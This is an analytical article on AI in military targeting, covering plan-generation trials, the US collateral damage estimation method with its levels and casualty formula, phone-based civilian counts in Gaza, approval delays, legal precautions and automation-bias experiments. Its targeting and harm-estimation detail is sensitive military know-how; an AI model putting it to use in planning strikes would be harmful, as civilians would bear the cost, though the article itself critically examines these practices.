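The 97 percent was also the best result from seven teams, and with a small number of plans, luck alone can make one tool look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93 percent on average. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so we can't tell how much of the 97 percent is luck. Testing the winning tool again on new problems would show whether its score holds up.

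In the decision model that the Air Force team uses, producing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out. By Amdahl's law, if all 13 steps took equally long, making this one instant would shorten the work by less than 8 percent. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### The time it takes to check

The Air Force judged whether the plans in DASH 3 were valid, but in its account it doesn't say who the evaluators were, whether they knew which plans came from a machine, or how long they took. An evaluator who knows that a plan came from a machine may be too harsh or too trusting. The time matters even more, because if experts needed an hour to find the invalid 3 percent, a commander who has to use a plan within minutes can't rely on the same check.

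A simple calculation shows the effect. Let g be the minutes needed to produce a set of plans, c the minutes needed to check one of them, and v the share that are valid. If a reviewer checks the plans one at a time until one passes, the average time to a usable plan is

g + c/v

This assumes that the reviewer is always right, that there are enough plans in the set, and that each plan has the same chance of being valid, independent of the others. The table uses the DASH 3 figures, counting the tool's time as a full minute, but the checking times are invented.

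| Minutes to check one plan | People's plans | Best tool's plans | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 29 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 50 | 16 | 3.1 |

The tool is still much faster, partly because reviewers reject fewer of its plans. But if someone spends 15 minutes checking each plan, the speedup falls from 19-fold to threefold, and human work takes up nearly all the remaining time. A commander could recover the 19-fold speedup by skipping the check, but would then act on a bad plan about 3 percent of the time with the best tool and 30 percent of the time with one like the weaker tool in DASH 2.

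In practice, the same mistake also tends to affect several options at once. A tool that doesn't account for clouds may include an infrared-guided weapon in all ten of its options, so a reviewer who rejects the first will find the same flaw in the other nine.

A later trial gives a rough idea of how much AI speeds up a longer piece of work. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified possible targets and other objects, matched weapons or other means to them, and produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The gain is still large, though far smaller than in the earlier trials, and it is more relevant because he was describing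 finished jobs. However, this is only one participant's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. The Air Force was still analyzing the data.

The same trial needed a separate program, which the Air Force calls an orchestrator, to pass data between different companies' tools. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that the service ran a further trial in July 2026 with tools that recommended actions against targets and produced courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that an official from the Air Force's research laboratory said government ownership of the orchestrator "significantly decreases integration bottlenecks".

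The results of any such trial also depend on what the evaluators counted as a bad plan. Ohlund said that the tools in DASH 3 accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. He didn't mention civilians, although battle managers also consider the risk to them when choosing a weapon. A plan to hit the launcher with the nearest large bomb could be fast, within fuel limits and tactically valid, but a collateral damage analyst might still have to reject it because of the houses across the road.

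## Estimating harm to civilians

Before anyone approves a strike on the missile launcher, an analyst has to estimate what the bomb would do to people in nearby houses. In the invented 120-minute chain, this took ten minutes. Software can do the arithmetic almost instantly, and could do so long before recent AI. Finding out how many people are in the houses takes much longer, and a fast estimate based on an old headcount can be badly wrong.

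The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method. The current version is classified, according to Defense Daily, and some details have probably changed.

### Five questions and five levels

The method requires answers to five questions before an attack:

1. Have staff positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic chemicals within the weapon's reach?
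3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, avoid the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The estimate of civilian harm covers people around the target, but it counts people inside only if civilians are also known to use the building. An analyst who trusted the outdated database entry for the Minab site could have correctly measured the distance to every neighboring house and still not counted the pupils in the school.

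To answer the second and third questions, the analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius is the greatest distance at which the weapon could do more than a set amount of harm, plus an allowance for inaccuracy. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, the result is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon and usually has a smaller circle. The distances below are examples from teaching slides by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (2018). The real distances depend on the weapon and are in restricted tables.

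| Level | What the analyst assumes | Example radius | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any non-nuclear weapon | 500 m | Almost any non-nuclear weapon |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | 200 m | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | 100 m | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The same, plus the type of building nearby | 20 m | Usually only with a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target |
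| 5 | The number of civilians likely to be hurt | none | The planned weapon, sometimes only by day or by night |

Suppose the launcher is parked 60 meters from a farmhouse. The house is inside the first three circles but outside the fourth, so the estimated harm is low at Level 4. The crew must use a suitable bomb with a delayed fuze. If the nearest aircraft doesn't carry one, somebody has to find another aircraft, which may take longer than the whole estimate.

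A strike with a low result can still harm civilians. In the first three levels, a person standing in the open at the edge of the circle can have almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 covers damage to buildings instead, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

Some targets need a Level 5 estimate whatever the distances are. A power station that serves both a base and a town is one example. For each affected building, the analyst calculates

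casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if the building reaches into the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half. The number of people comes from a table that lists separate figures for homes, schools, hospitals and other buildings by day, by night and during special events. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings and rounds up the total.

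The teaching slides give the example of a headquarters where a strike would cause an estimated 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, so the planners allow only a night attack. If staff finish that estimate at nine in the morning, the strike still has to wait until dark, no matter how quickly they calculated it.

In the 2015 version, the analyst compares the total with a cutoff in the rules of engagement. If the total is at or below the cutoff at some time of day, the result is low for that time. If the total is above the cutoff at every time of day, the result is "5 High", and the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated that power.

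US doctrine dropped the cutoff in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and that it keeps updating the method. Sarah Holewinski, head of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, said the cutoff had forced commanders to discuss how much harm was acceptable. Orders for a particular operation can presumably still set limits, but outsiders can't see them.

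There seem to be no published times for any of the five levels, so the ten minutes in the invented chain are only a guess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say only that a trained analyst can produce an estimate quickly. When time is very short, a controller on the ground or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded version with more risk, and it normally can't include Level 4. At the other extreme, an estimate for a chemical plant may need a specialist agency's model of the toxic cloud.

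### What software already did in 2009

The calculation is the easiest part to automate, and it needs no AI. A program looks up the radius, draws the circle, measures the distance to the nearest house and multiplies the figures for each building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) authorized two programs for this work, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage, eight years before Project Maven began. Computer models of weapon effects also helped produce the radii.

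A company that promises an estimate in seconds should therefore compare its product with those programs. Comparing it with an analyst who uses a ruler and printed tables would credit the product with time the US military saved long ago.

Collecting the data takes longer. For Level 4, someone has to work out how each nearby building is built, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as time-consuming. Computer vision could plausibly speed this up, though an overhead image shows the roof much better than the walls. Programs also need accurate positions for hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Plotting a hospital 100 meters from its true position can turn a high estimate of harm into a low one.

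The number of people inside a building is even harder to estimate. The standard table gives the number of people who normally use each type of building, but during a war they may have fled or crowded into the one house with a working well. The analyst has to warn the commander if the images are more than 90 days old, but a family can move in an hour after an image is taken. The method also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians unless intelligence can predict them. The Joint Chiefs call the estimates "perishable", and an estimate based on recent observation stays valid only while staff keep that information current.

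In the last part, the commander has to judge, with a lawyer's advice, whether 12 expected casualties are excessive given what the attack would achieve. Analysts make smaller judgments too. If the houses near the launcher differ, an analyst can base the casualty estimate on the nearest one or the weakest one, and using the weakest may raise the estimate. Somebody has to choose which rule to use, but a program can then apply it instantly.

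### Phone signals in Gaza

The best-known automated estimates of who is inside a building come from Israel's war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts four digital tools that the Israeli military used there, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack. In October 2023, journalists saw a related system in a military office in Beersheba. Its map, according to Human Rights Watch, divided Gaza into 620 sections and colored each by how fully its residents had evacuated. The system reportedly tracked more than a million mobile phones.

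This is a reasonable way to follow a mass evacuation, because a prewar census would be useless once hundreds of thousands of people had moved, and nobody could count them one by one. The method becomes a problem when officers use the figure for a whole area to decide about one building.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to Firstpost, the investigation found that the Israeli military often relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. The model was based mainly on estimates of phone use rather than lengthy surveillance of a single building, which officers might otherwise have ordered.

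The Turkish broadcaster TRT World, relaying another outlet's investigation, describes one such check, used when Israeli forces were considering strikes on 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the active phones in the area and compared the number with an estimate of the total population. If less than 25 percent of the population seemed to be there, the system cleared the bombing. Anonymous sources said the system did not account for phones that were switched off, children without phones or places with poor signal.

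These gaps can make a large difference. In an invented example, a district has 10,000 residents who normally have 4,000 active phones. One day only 900 phones are active, or 22.5 percent, so the software estimates that 2,250 people remain and clears the strike. If half of the 3,100 missing phones are still in the district but have flat batteries, about 61 percent of residents remain, or more than 6,000 people. Better arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because a phone with a flat battery looks the same in the data as one that has left the district.

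Sources told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, of a similar problem with individual buildings, where some systems often misjudged how many other people were with a target, Fortune (2024) reports. In the copy of the investigation held by the AI Incident Database, +972 adds that on several occasions officers didn't know the targeted man was out because they hadn't checked the information in real time. That check would have taken time, but it might have prevented both errors.

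The Israeli military rejects the broader criticism. It told The Washington Post that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, the NZ Herald reported. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on the systems' recommendations. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its methods consistently followed the law, according to The Forward. It also said Hamas places itself among civilians.

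A phone count is probably better than an old census alone, and the military may have information that the critics lack. But no public data compare its estimates with the number of people who were actually inside a building, and an officer who signs off on an estimate can't correct it without other evidence about that building.

It is also unclear how many deaths resulted from bad estimates. Kingsley reports that at the start of the war, the military let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In November 2023 it halved that limit for low-level targets. Under the earlier rule, an accurate estimate of 15 people in a house would not necessarily have stopped a strike, so some of the harm came from the limit and not from the software.

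### Twenty people in a house for four

A smaller invented example shows why a faster computer doesn't fix a wrong headcount. A two-story house near a target has 2,000 square feet of floor space, all of it within the inner half of the circle. A census counts four people there, or two per 1,000 square feet. In fact, 20 people are sheltering in the house because relatives have fled there. The rules of the operation let the local commander approve a strike with up to five expected casualties.

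| Source of the headcount | People per 1,000 square feet | Estimated casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2 | 4 | Low |
| Census, cut by 75 percent because most phones have left the district | 0.5 | 1 | Low |
| The people actually there | 10 | 20 | High |

Every row uses the same formula, and a computer can calculate each one in less than a second. Adjusting the census with phone data makes the estimate look more up to date but moves it further from the truth, because when most of a district's houses empty, their residents may gather in the few that still seem safe. A more detailed model of the blast wouldn't help, since the estimate already assumes that everyone in the house will be hurt.

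Only new information about the house can correct the error. A phone call to a neighbor might provide it in two minutes, if staff know a neighbor they can trust. Otherwise a drone crew may have to watch the door. Suppose each person inside steps out at random, once every four hours on average. The crew would expect five exits an hour if 20 people were inside, and one if four were. Even with 20 people inside, there is a 43 percent chance (e^(−5/6)) that nobody comes out in the first ten minutes.

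If the crew watches for an hour and treats three or more exits as a sign of a crowd, it will recognize the crowded house about 88 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary house for a crowded one about 8 percent of the time. As with the child in the courtyard, the crew would have to watch longer if people hide from aircraft, and faster software wouldn't shorten the wait.

### When a quick estimate slows the strike

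The estimate also affects how long approval takes. Say a local commander needs 10 minutes to approve a strike and a higher headquarters needs 90. If the estimate takes e minutes and a share h of strikes has to go up, the average time for both steps is

e + 10 + 80h

Suppose analysts working by hand need ten minutes and send up one strike in ten. New software does the estimate in one minute, but it treats every house as the weakest type, so more results come out high. (All these numbers are invented too.)

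| | Minutes for the estimate | Share sent up | Average minutes for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 10% | 28 |
| Fast software, weakest building assumed | 1 | 25% | 31 |
| Fast software, better building data | 1 | 5% | 15 |

In the second row, software that is ten times faster makes the process three minutes slower. In the third, most of the gain comes from the better data, because the faster calculation saves only nine minutes, while avoiding a single referral saves 80. An analyst could get a similar benefit by spending a few extra minutes on a Level 4 check that shows a smaller bomb would spare the farmhouse.

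Undercounting civilians can save the same 80 minutes. With the census figure of four, the local commander can approve the strike near the crowded house, and the estimate and approval take 11 minutes. With the correct figure of 20, the estimate and approval take 91 minutes, plus the hour spent watching the door. A headquarters that measures only speed would record the undercount as an improvement. Catching the error requires comparing the estimates with what investigators find after the strikes. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the US method wherever it systematically predicts too few or too many casualties.

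A force can also avoid referrals by raising the limit. When Israel let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians, strikes within that limit presumably no longer had to wait for a more senior officer's approval. Anyone comparing approval times before and after new software arrives should therefore check whether the limit also changed.

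## Legal review and approval

After staff have identified the launcher, chosen a bomb and estimated the harm to people nearby, they still need a lawyer's advice and a commander's decision. Many people who write about military AI think this is now the slowest part of the chain. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that software can cut the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but that as long as a person has to decide, "the cycle runs at human speed". It adds that an enemy who let machines decide would get through the same cycle far faster.

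Amdahl's law supports the argument when the other steps take little time. In the earlier example of a drone already watching the launcher, human checks took 35 of the 37 minutes, though legal review and approval took only ten of those 35.

The article's figures come from computer security and measure the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a person has to review every repair, attackers may well exploit a flaw before it is fixed. But a cyberattack, unlike a strike, doesn't require flying a weapon to the target, and engineers can usually undo a bad repair. The article acknowledges that the question is much harder when lives are at stake. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about the approval of strikes.

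### Three delays in one approval

An approval that takes ten minutes might involve very little thinking. Staff may spend most of that time trying to reach the commander by phone, or the commander may be on the line waiting for someone to explain the drone footage.

| Delay | What is happening | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Staff are looking for someone with the power to approve | An approver on duty in the room, or a lower rank with the same power |
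| Informing | Staff are sending evidence and answering questions | Shared screens, good summaries, evidence gathered beforehand |
| Deliberating | The commander and the lawyer are weighing what they know | Clear orders, practice, or less thought |

Deliberation is the only part of approval that has to run at human speed. Suppose the ten minutes for approval in the invented chain consist of four minutes to reach the approver, four to inform them and two for them to deliberate. Giving the power to approve to an officer already in the room removes the first four minutes, and software that halves the time spent informing them removes two more. Approval then takes four minutes, with deliberation still taking two.

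Approval can also overlap with the flight. In the invented chain, each takes ten minutes, so if the aircraft heads for the launcher while the lawyer and commander confer, the chain falls from 77 minutes to 67. Abolishing legal review and approval would shorten it by the same amount. If approval takes longer than the flight, it adds only the difference. The aircraft will sometimes fly for nothing because the commander refuses, and overlapping doesn't help when a drone is already overhead.

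### Afghanistan in 2001

People were complaining about slow approvals long before Project Maven. Benjamin Lambeth's *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a study for the think tank RAND, describes the American air war that began in Afghanistan in October 2001. Better links between drones, aircraft and headquarters had often cut the time from sensor to shooter from hours or days to less than ten minutes. Approving urgent targets then became the main source of delay.

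The air operations center was in Saudi Arabia, while US Central Command, which controlled approvals, was in Tampa, Florida, eight time zones away. When the fighting peaked, the people with the power to approve strikes were often asleep. At first Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld kept the final say over all "sensitive" targets. This proved unworkable within two days, and General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, received the power to approve most of them. In November he was allowed to delegate this power to his director of operations, who was also in Tampa, but the air commander in Saudi Arabia never received it.

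On the first night, an armed Predator drone watched a convoy leave a Taliban compound near Kandahar and stop at a building. One expert took the building for a mosque and another for a house. Some of those watching thought they saw Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, get out of a vehicle. Franks was reportedly inclined to approve a strike, but his lawyer warned that the convoy might be a trick to make the Americans kill civilians. The rules also required Washington's consent. Rumsfeld gave it immediately, but the man had disappeared by the time staff obtained it.

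This case involved all three delays. Staff had to reach Washington, they disagreed about the building, and the lawyer had a doubt that Franks took seriously. Rumsfeld seems to have decided almost immediately.

In another case, almost all the delay came from informing the decision. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Afghan warlord allied with the United States, learned that a Taliban commander was using one of his former houses. A Predator found the house, and an aircraft could have destroyed it within minutes. Central Command's intelligence director wanted a second source, so he faxed photographs to the region for Dostum to confirm. They took three days to reach him, and by then the Taliban had left. The request was sensible because Dostum had tried several times to get American aircraft to bomb his rivals. A modern data link could probably have delivered the photographs in minutes, cutting the delay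 without removing the check.

Faster approval would not have prevented a third missed opportunity, because the problem was identifying the targets. Near Mazar-i-Sharif, Franks approved an attack on a convoy of about 1,500 suspected fighters, provided that all of them were enemy forces. A closer look showed only 500 people. Nobody could tell whether they were all fighters, and they eventually dispersed.

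RAND cites reports that the air operations center had top Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders in its sights as many as ten times in six weeks and never got clearance in time. That figure may be unreliable because Lambeth wrote the study for Central Command's air component and interviewed many of its officers, who had lost the argument with Central Command's headquarters in Tampa over who should control approvals. It is also hard to tell a missed chance to kill a leader from a mistaken strike that somebody prevented, unless investigators later find out who was in the vehicles.

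Much of the delay came from policy rather than the law of war. President Bush wanted to avoid anything that looked like a war on Afghans or Islam. If a strike might kill even one civilian, staff had to prepare a briefing for Central Command in Tampa, and Franks had to review it. Officers at the air operations center accepted these limits but complained that people in Tampa applied them.

### Giving the power to someone who is awake

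Delegation can remove much of the delay in reaching an approver without AI. Some American bombers in the Afghan war flew from Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and Britain insisted on approving their targets. Officials in London eventually got tired of being woken at four in the morning and gave their representative at Central Command more authority to approve targets.

If an approver is asleep for a third of the day and needs 30 minutes to wake up and get on a secure line, they add an average of ten minutes to each request. Three such approvers called one after another add 30 minutes, while an officer on duty around the clock adds almost no delay.

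Approval can take much longer with a larger group. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, more than a dozen countries voted on possible targets, and approving each one took an average of 14 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). If software had read an image instantly instead of in an hour, that wait would have been 0.3 percent shorter.

Commanders can also approve a whole class of targets in advance. An order might let crews attack any missile launcher in a certain valley if they have positively identified it, no house is within 200 meters and the bomb is below a certain size. When a launcher appears, the crew and the staff only have to establish that the strike meets those conditions. Major General Daniel Leaf, then in charge of the Air Force's operational requirements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the time can fall almost to zero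 if an aircraft is available and its crew already has permission. The magazine's 2002 article *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a B-52 bomber strike that took 19 minutes, in which the controller already had authority to attack certain kinds of target, such as tanks.

Say that 70 percent of launchers meet the conditions and take one minute to confirm, while the others still need a 30-minute approval. (These numbers are invented.) The average is

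0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 9.7 minutes

which is less than a third of what it was. The lawyer may also have more time to think than before. If a lawyer spends an eight-hour day on an order that covers 100 strikes, that comes to almost five minutes per strike, and no strike has to wait for it.

One mistake in the order affects every strike made under it. If the map of houses leaves out a new refugee camp, the 200-meter rule won't protect anyone there, however carefully the lawyer worded it. Someone has to keep the map current and notice when the order's conditions no longer make sense.

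Advance approval also suits some targets better than others. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on oversight describes a hypothetical case in which an enemy commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire. A strike on him in his compound would be lawful, but killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A junior officer with delegated authority may be able to apply the law but know nothing about the talks. Strikes on missile launchers raise such policy questions much less often, so they are better suited to advance approval.

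### What the law requires in the time available

Under the law of war, commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect, which is the rule of proportionality. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student, applies the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* to AI in Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). The manual's examples of precautions include:

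- reviewing how reliable the information about a target is
- checking its position against lists of protected sites
- looking again at previously approved targets at reasonable intervals
- gathering more information, for example by sending a drone
- confirming during the attack that the object is the intended one

The law sets no minimum time for these steps, and the manual treats the time available as one factor in which precautions are feasible. The law also doesn't require a lawyer to clear every strike, but Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary.

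Ezekannagha writes about counterfire, which means shooting at the enemy's artillery. A commander whose troops are being shelled may have to act on incomplete information, but staff planning to attack a battery tomorrow can do more checks, and the law expects them to. By the same reasoning, a five-second look might be defensible for a gun that is firing but very hard to defend for a bridge that has been on file for a year.

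Faster software can therefore raise the legal standard. Suppose the launcher will stay at its firing point for 90 minutes. The original 120-minute chain was too slow to catch it, but the 77-minute chain leaves 13 minutes to spare. A commander who doesn't use any of that time to look at the farmhouse again would need a good reason. An officer writing in Articles of War argues that better tools raise expectations in this way, and that officers have to understand those tools and question their assumptions. This is one officer's reading, but it follows fairly naturally from the word "feasible".

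She also warns that a person's formal approval may mean little if the operator can't edit or override the weapon and amount of force that the software proposes. In that case the software is effectively making the legal judgment. She wants units to specify who may change the settings for weapon choice, civilian harm estimates and lists of protected sites. Those settings could affect more strikes than any single approval, so an inspector should probably ask for a record of any changes.

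Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that legal scholars have paid much less attention to decision-support systems than to weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

### Lawyers in a faster war

Some officers expect legal advice to become harder to get just when commanders have more decisions to make. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that General Murray of Army Futures Command recalled how the command's lawyer used to stand at the map board with the other key staff and "always got a say". Those discussions usually took some time, and he expected them to become rare. He raised the problem at a conference on the law of future war but didn't offer a solution.

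Major Matthew Smith, in *Empowering Army Leaders*, expects communications to be unreliable and staffs to be scattered in a large war, partly because the enemy will attack command posts. A commander may then be unable to reach a lawyer. An AI program at headquarters can't help if the enemy has jammed the link to it. Smith proposes a new approach to legal training that would let officers recognize more legal problems themselves.

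Modirzadeh (2025) studied the thinking behind such proposals through military documents and conversations with current and former legal advisers from the United States and its allies. These lawyers see a mismatch between what people now expect of the law and what an army could do in a war with an opponent such as China. They want to keep the law of war but define its demands in terms they consider credible in such a war. The Afghan case gives them a reasonable argument, because a rule that sends every strike that might kill a civilian to a four-star general goes well beyond what the law requires and would be unworkable with hundreds of urgent targets a day. The danger is that "feasible" could come to mean whatever commanders have time for, even when they set the schedule themselves.

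Software could also help the reviewers. The article in War on the Rocks suggests using AI to find earlier cases, flag allies' concerns and generate arguments against each proposed strike while people are still considering it. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike does part of this by searching the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A lawyer who gets a specific objection within seconds may learn more in two minutes than one who reads the whole file in ten. But reviewers also need time to deal with false objections, and according to the article, questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

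### Seconds per decision

Critics often divide a period by the number of targets to show how little time a person has for each one. The calculation is

seconds per decision = number of reviewers × seconds available / number of decisions

The table assumes a single reviewer.

| Figure | Seconds per decision | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strikes in 24 hours | 86 | Strikes on the first day of the Iran war |
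| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 | Maven's reported processing capacity |
| 30 targets an hour, then 80 | 120, then 45 | One officer's estimate without and with Maven |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 | A goal of the US Army |

War on the Rocks uses an average of 86 seconds per target and notes that existing review processes were not designed for such a pace. But this figure is almost useless as an estimate of how long anyone considered a target. Twenty approvers working in parallel could spend 29 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. If commanders had approved 800 of the targets before the war, a single approver would have had more than seven minutes for each of the other 200. The average can also overstate the time available, because strikes come in waves. If 300 targets needed approval in the same hour, a lone approver would have 12 seconds for each.

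The 17-second figure is based on Maven's capacity with language models, not on 5,000 actual approvals. Even so, Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind commanders' decisions is moving so fast that it is eroding their ability to verify things. She is concerned about the evidence commanders receive, so a commander could have plenty of time to decide and still rely on a file that nobody had checked properly.

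The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes dismissals. If one person could dismiss 950 obvious mistakes in a second each, 53 seconds would remain for each of the other 50 decisions. Army Times describes the goal as helping "a commander" process that many decisions, which sounds like one person, but Probasco writes of firing units in the plural. Fifty units working in parallel would have three minutes for each decision. Because this is only a goal, it would be wrong to cite 3.6 seconds as the time soldiers actually take per decision.

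A US officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven let one person sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour instead of 30. At that top rate, the time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. A second person checking the same targets in parallel would bring the total human review time per target back up to 90 seconds without slowing approvals. The officer could also keep to 30 targets an hour, which would take 22.5 minutes at the faster pace, and spend the other 37.5 minutes on the difficult ones.

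### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The same officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites the remark as a sign that people are becoming less involved in targeting. The officer seems to have been accepting the software's conclusions about targets, which happens before a commander approves a strike. Quick agreement can be fine when the image shows a tank in open desert, and the quote doesn't show how often the officer disagreed. But it suggests that some of these decisions took far less than 45 seconds.

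Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that, according to an internal check, Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

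The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer. It covers the check of a name and does not include finding the person or estimating harm to others.

If the account is right, the check was poor for reasons beyond its speed. Confirming that a target was a man would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or police officer. The number of names did not make 20-second checks unavoidable either. At an hour per person, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 people in about 46 days. Some targets would have moved in that time, and the force would have had to choose between the pace of its strikes and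 a more thorough check.

### Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

A reviewer is useful only if they sometimes refuse approval when the machine is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, test whether people catch the machine's mistakes.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an airplane was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people with the most knowledge. This suggests that training may help, though a short course might leave officers with the level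 of knowledge at which automation bias is strongest.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments that came closer to a strike decision. Participants saw a rapid series of images labeled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label for one of them. A robot gave its opinion, and participants decided whether to attack. The robot disagreed at random, but when it did, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, which made their decisions substantially worse.

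An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A person working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases. The machine's answer differs from the person's in 50 of those cases, chosen at random, including 35 in which the person was right and 15 in which the person was wrong. If the person switches to the machine's answer 60 percent of the time, 21 right answers become wrong and only 9 wrong answers become right. With the machine, the person is right in 58 cases instead of 70.

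Both studies used members of the public, who faced no real consequences and did not have months of experience with the software. Trained officers may do better, but they may also trust a system more after it has been right hundreds of times. A quick look at a flashing image is fairly similar to a rushed review, because in both cases the person has little evidence to contradict the machine.

The Cipher Brief describes the resulting dilemma well. If a reviewer repeats the machine's work, most of the time saved disappears, but if the reviewer doesn't, there is little point in having one. Forces can escape part of this dilemma by spending more time on the doubtful cases. The table assumes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong. A five-minute review catches 70 percent of the errors it sees, and a 20-second review catches 10 percent. In the last row, the software sorts out 200 doubtful files that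 contain 60 of the 100 errors. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Method | Hours of review | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes for every file | 83 | 70 |
| 20 seconds for every file | 6 | 10 |
| Five minutes for the 200 doubtful files, 20 seconds for the rest | 21 | 46 |

The mixed method catches about two-thirds as many errors as the full review in a quarter of the time, but it misses nearly all the errors the software is confident about. A headquarters could test for those by slipping files with known mistakes into the pile and counting how many the reviewers reject.

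### When prediction gets cheap

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as the chance that a long vehicle is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. When prediction becomes easier, organizations use more of it, so they need more of what makes it useful, including good data and human judgment, just as cheaper cars increase the demand for roads.

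A small calculation separates prediction from judgment. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the cost of destroying something else. Looking only at these costs and benefits, an attack is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

If hitting a bus by mistake is four times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the vehicle must be more than 80 percent likely to be a launcher to justify a strike. If the mistake is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95 percent. A program's estimate of 90 percent meets the first threshold but not the second. Someone has to choose between them by deciding how much the lives of the people on a bus are worth compared with stopping a missile. The law also sets limits that no military benefit can override.

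Faster detection can create more of these hard cases. If one detection in ten falls close to the threshold, going from 100 to 1,000 detections a day raises the number of hard cases from 10 to 100. Goldfarb and Lindsay would therefore agree with The Cipher Brief that human judgment can become scarce. But their argument suggests that a force should train and employ more people who can exercise it, rather than try to do without them.

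Goldfarb and Lindsay do expect automation to work where data are good and people agree on what they want. Defending a ship against an incoming missile comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, since the missile is plainly hostile and the crew may have only a minute or two. The launcher beside the wood is a harder case because its crew hides, uses decoys and may park next to a farmhouse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack the data and complicate the judgments an automated force depends on.

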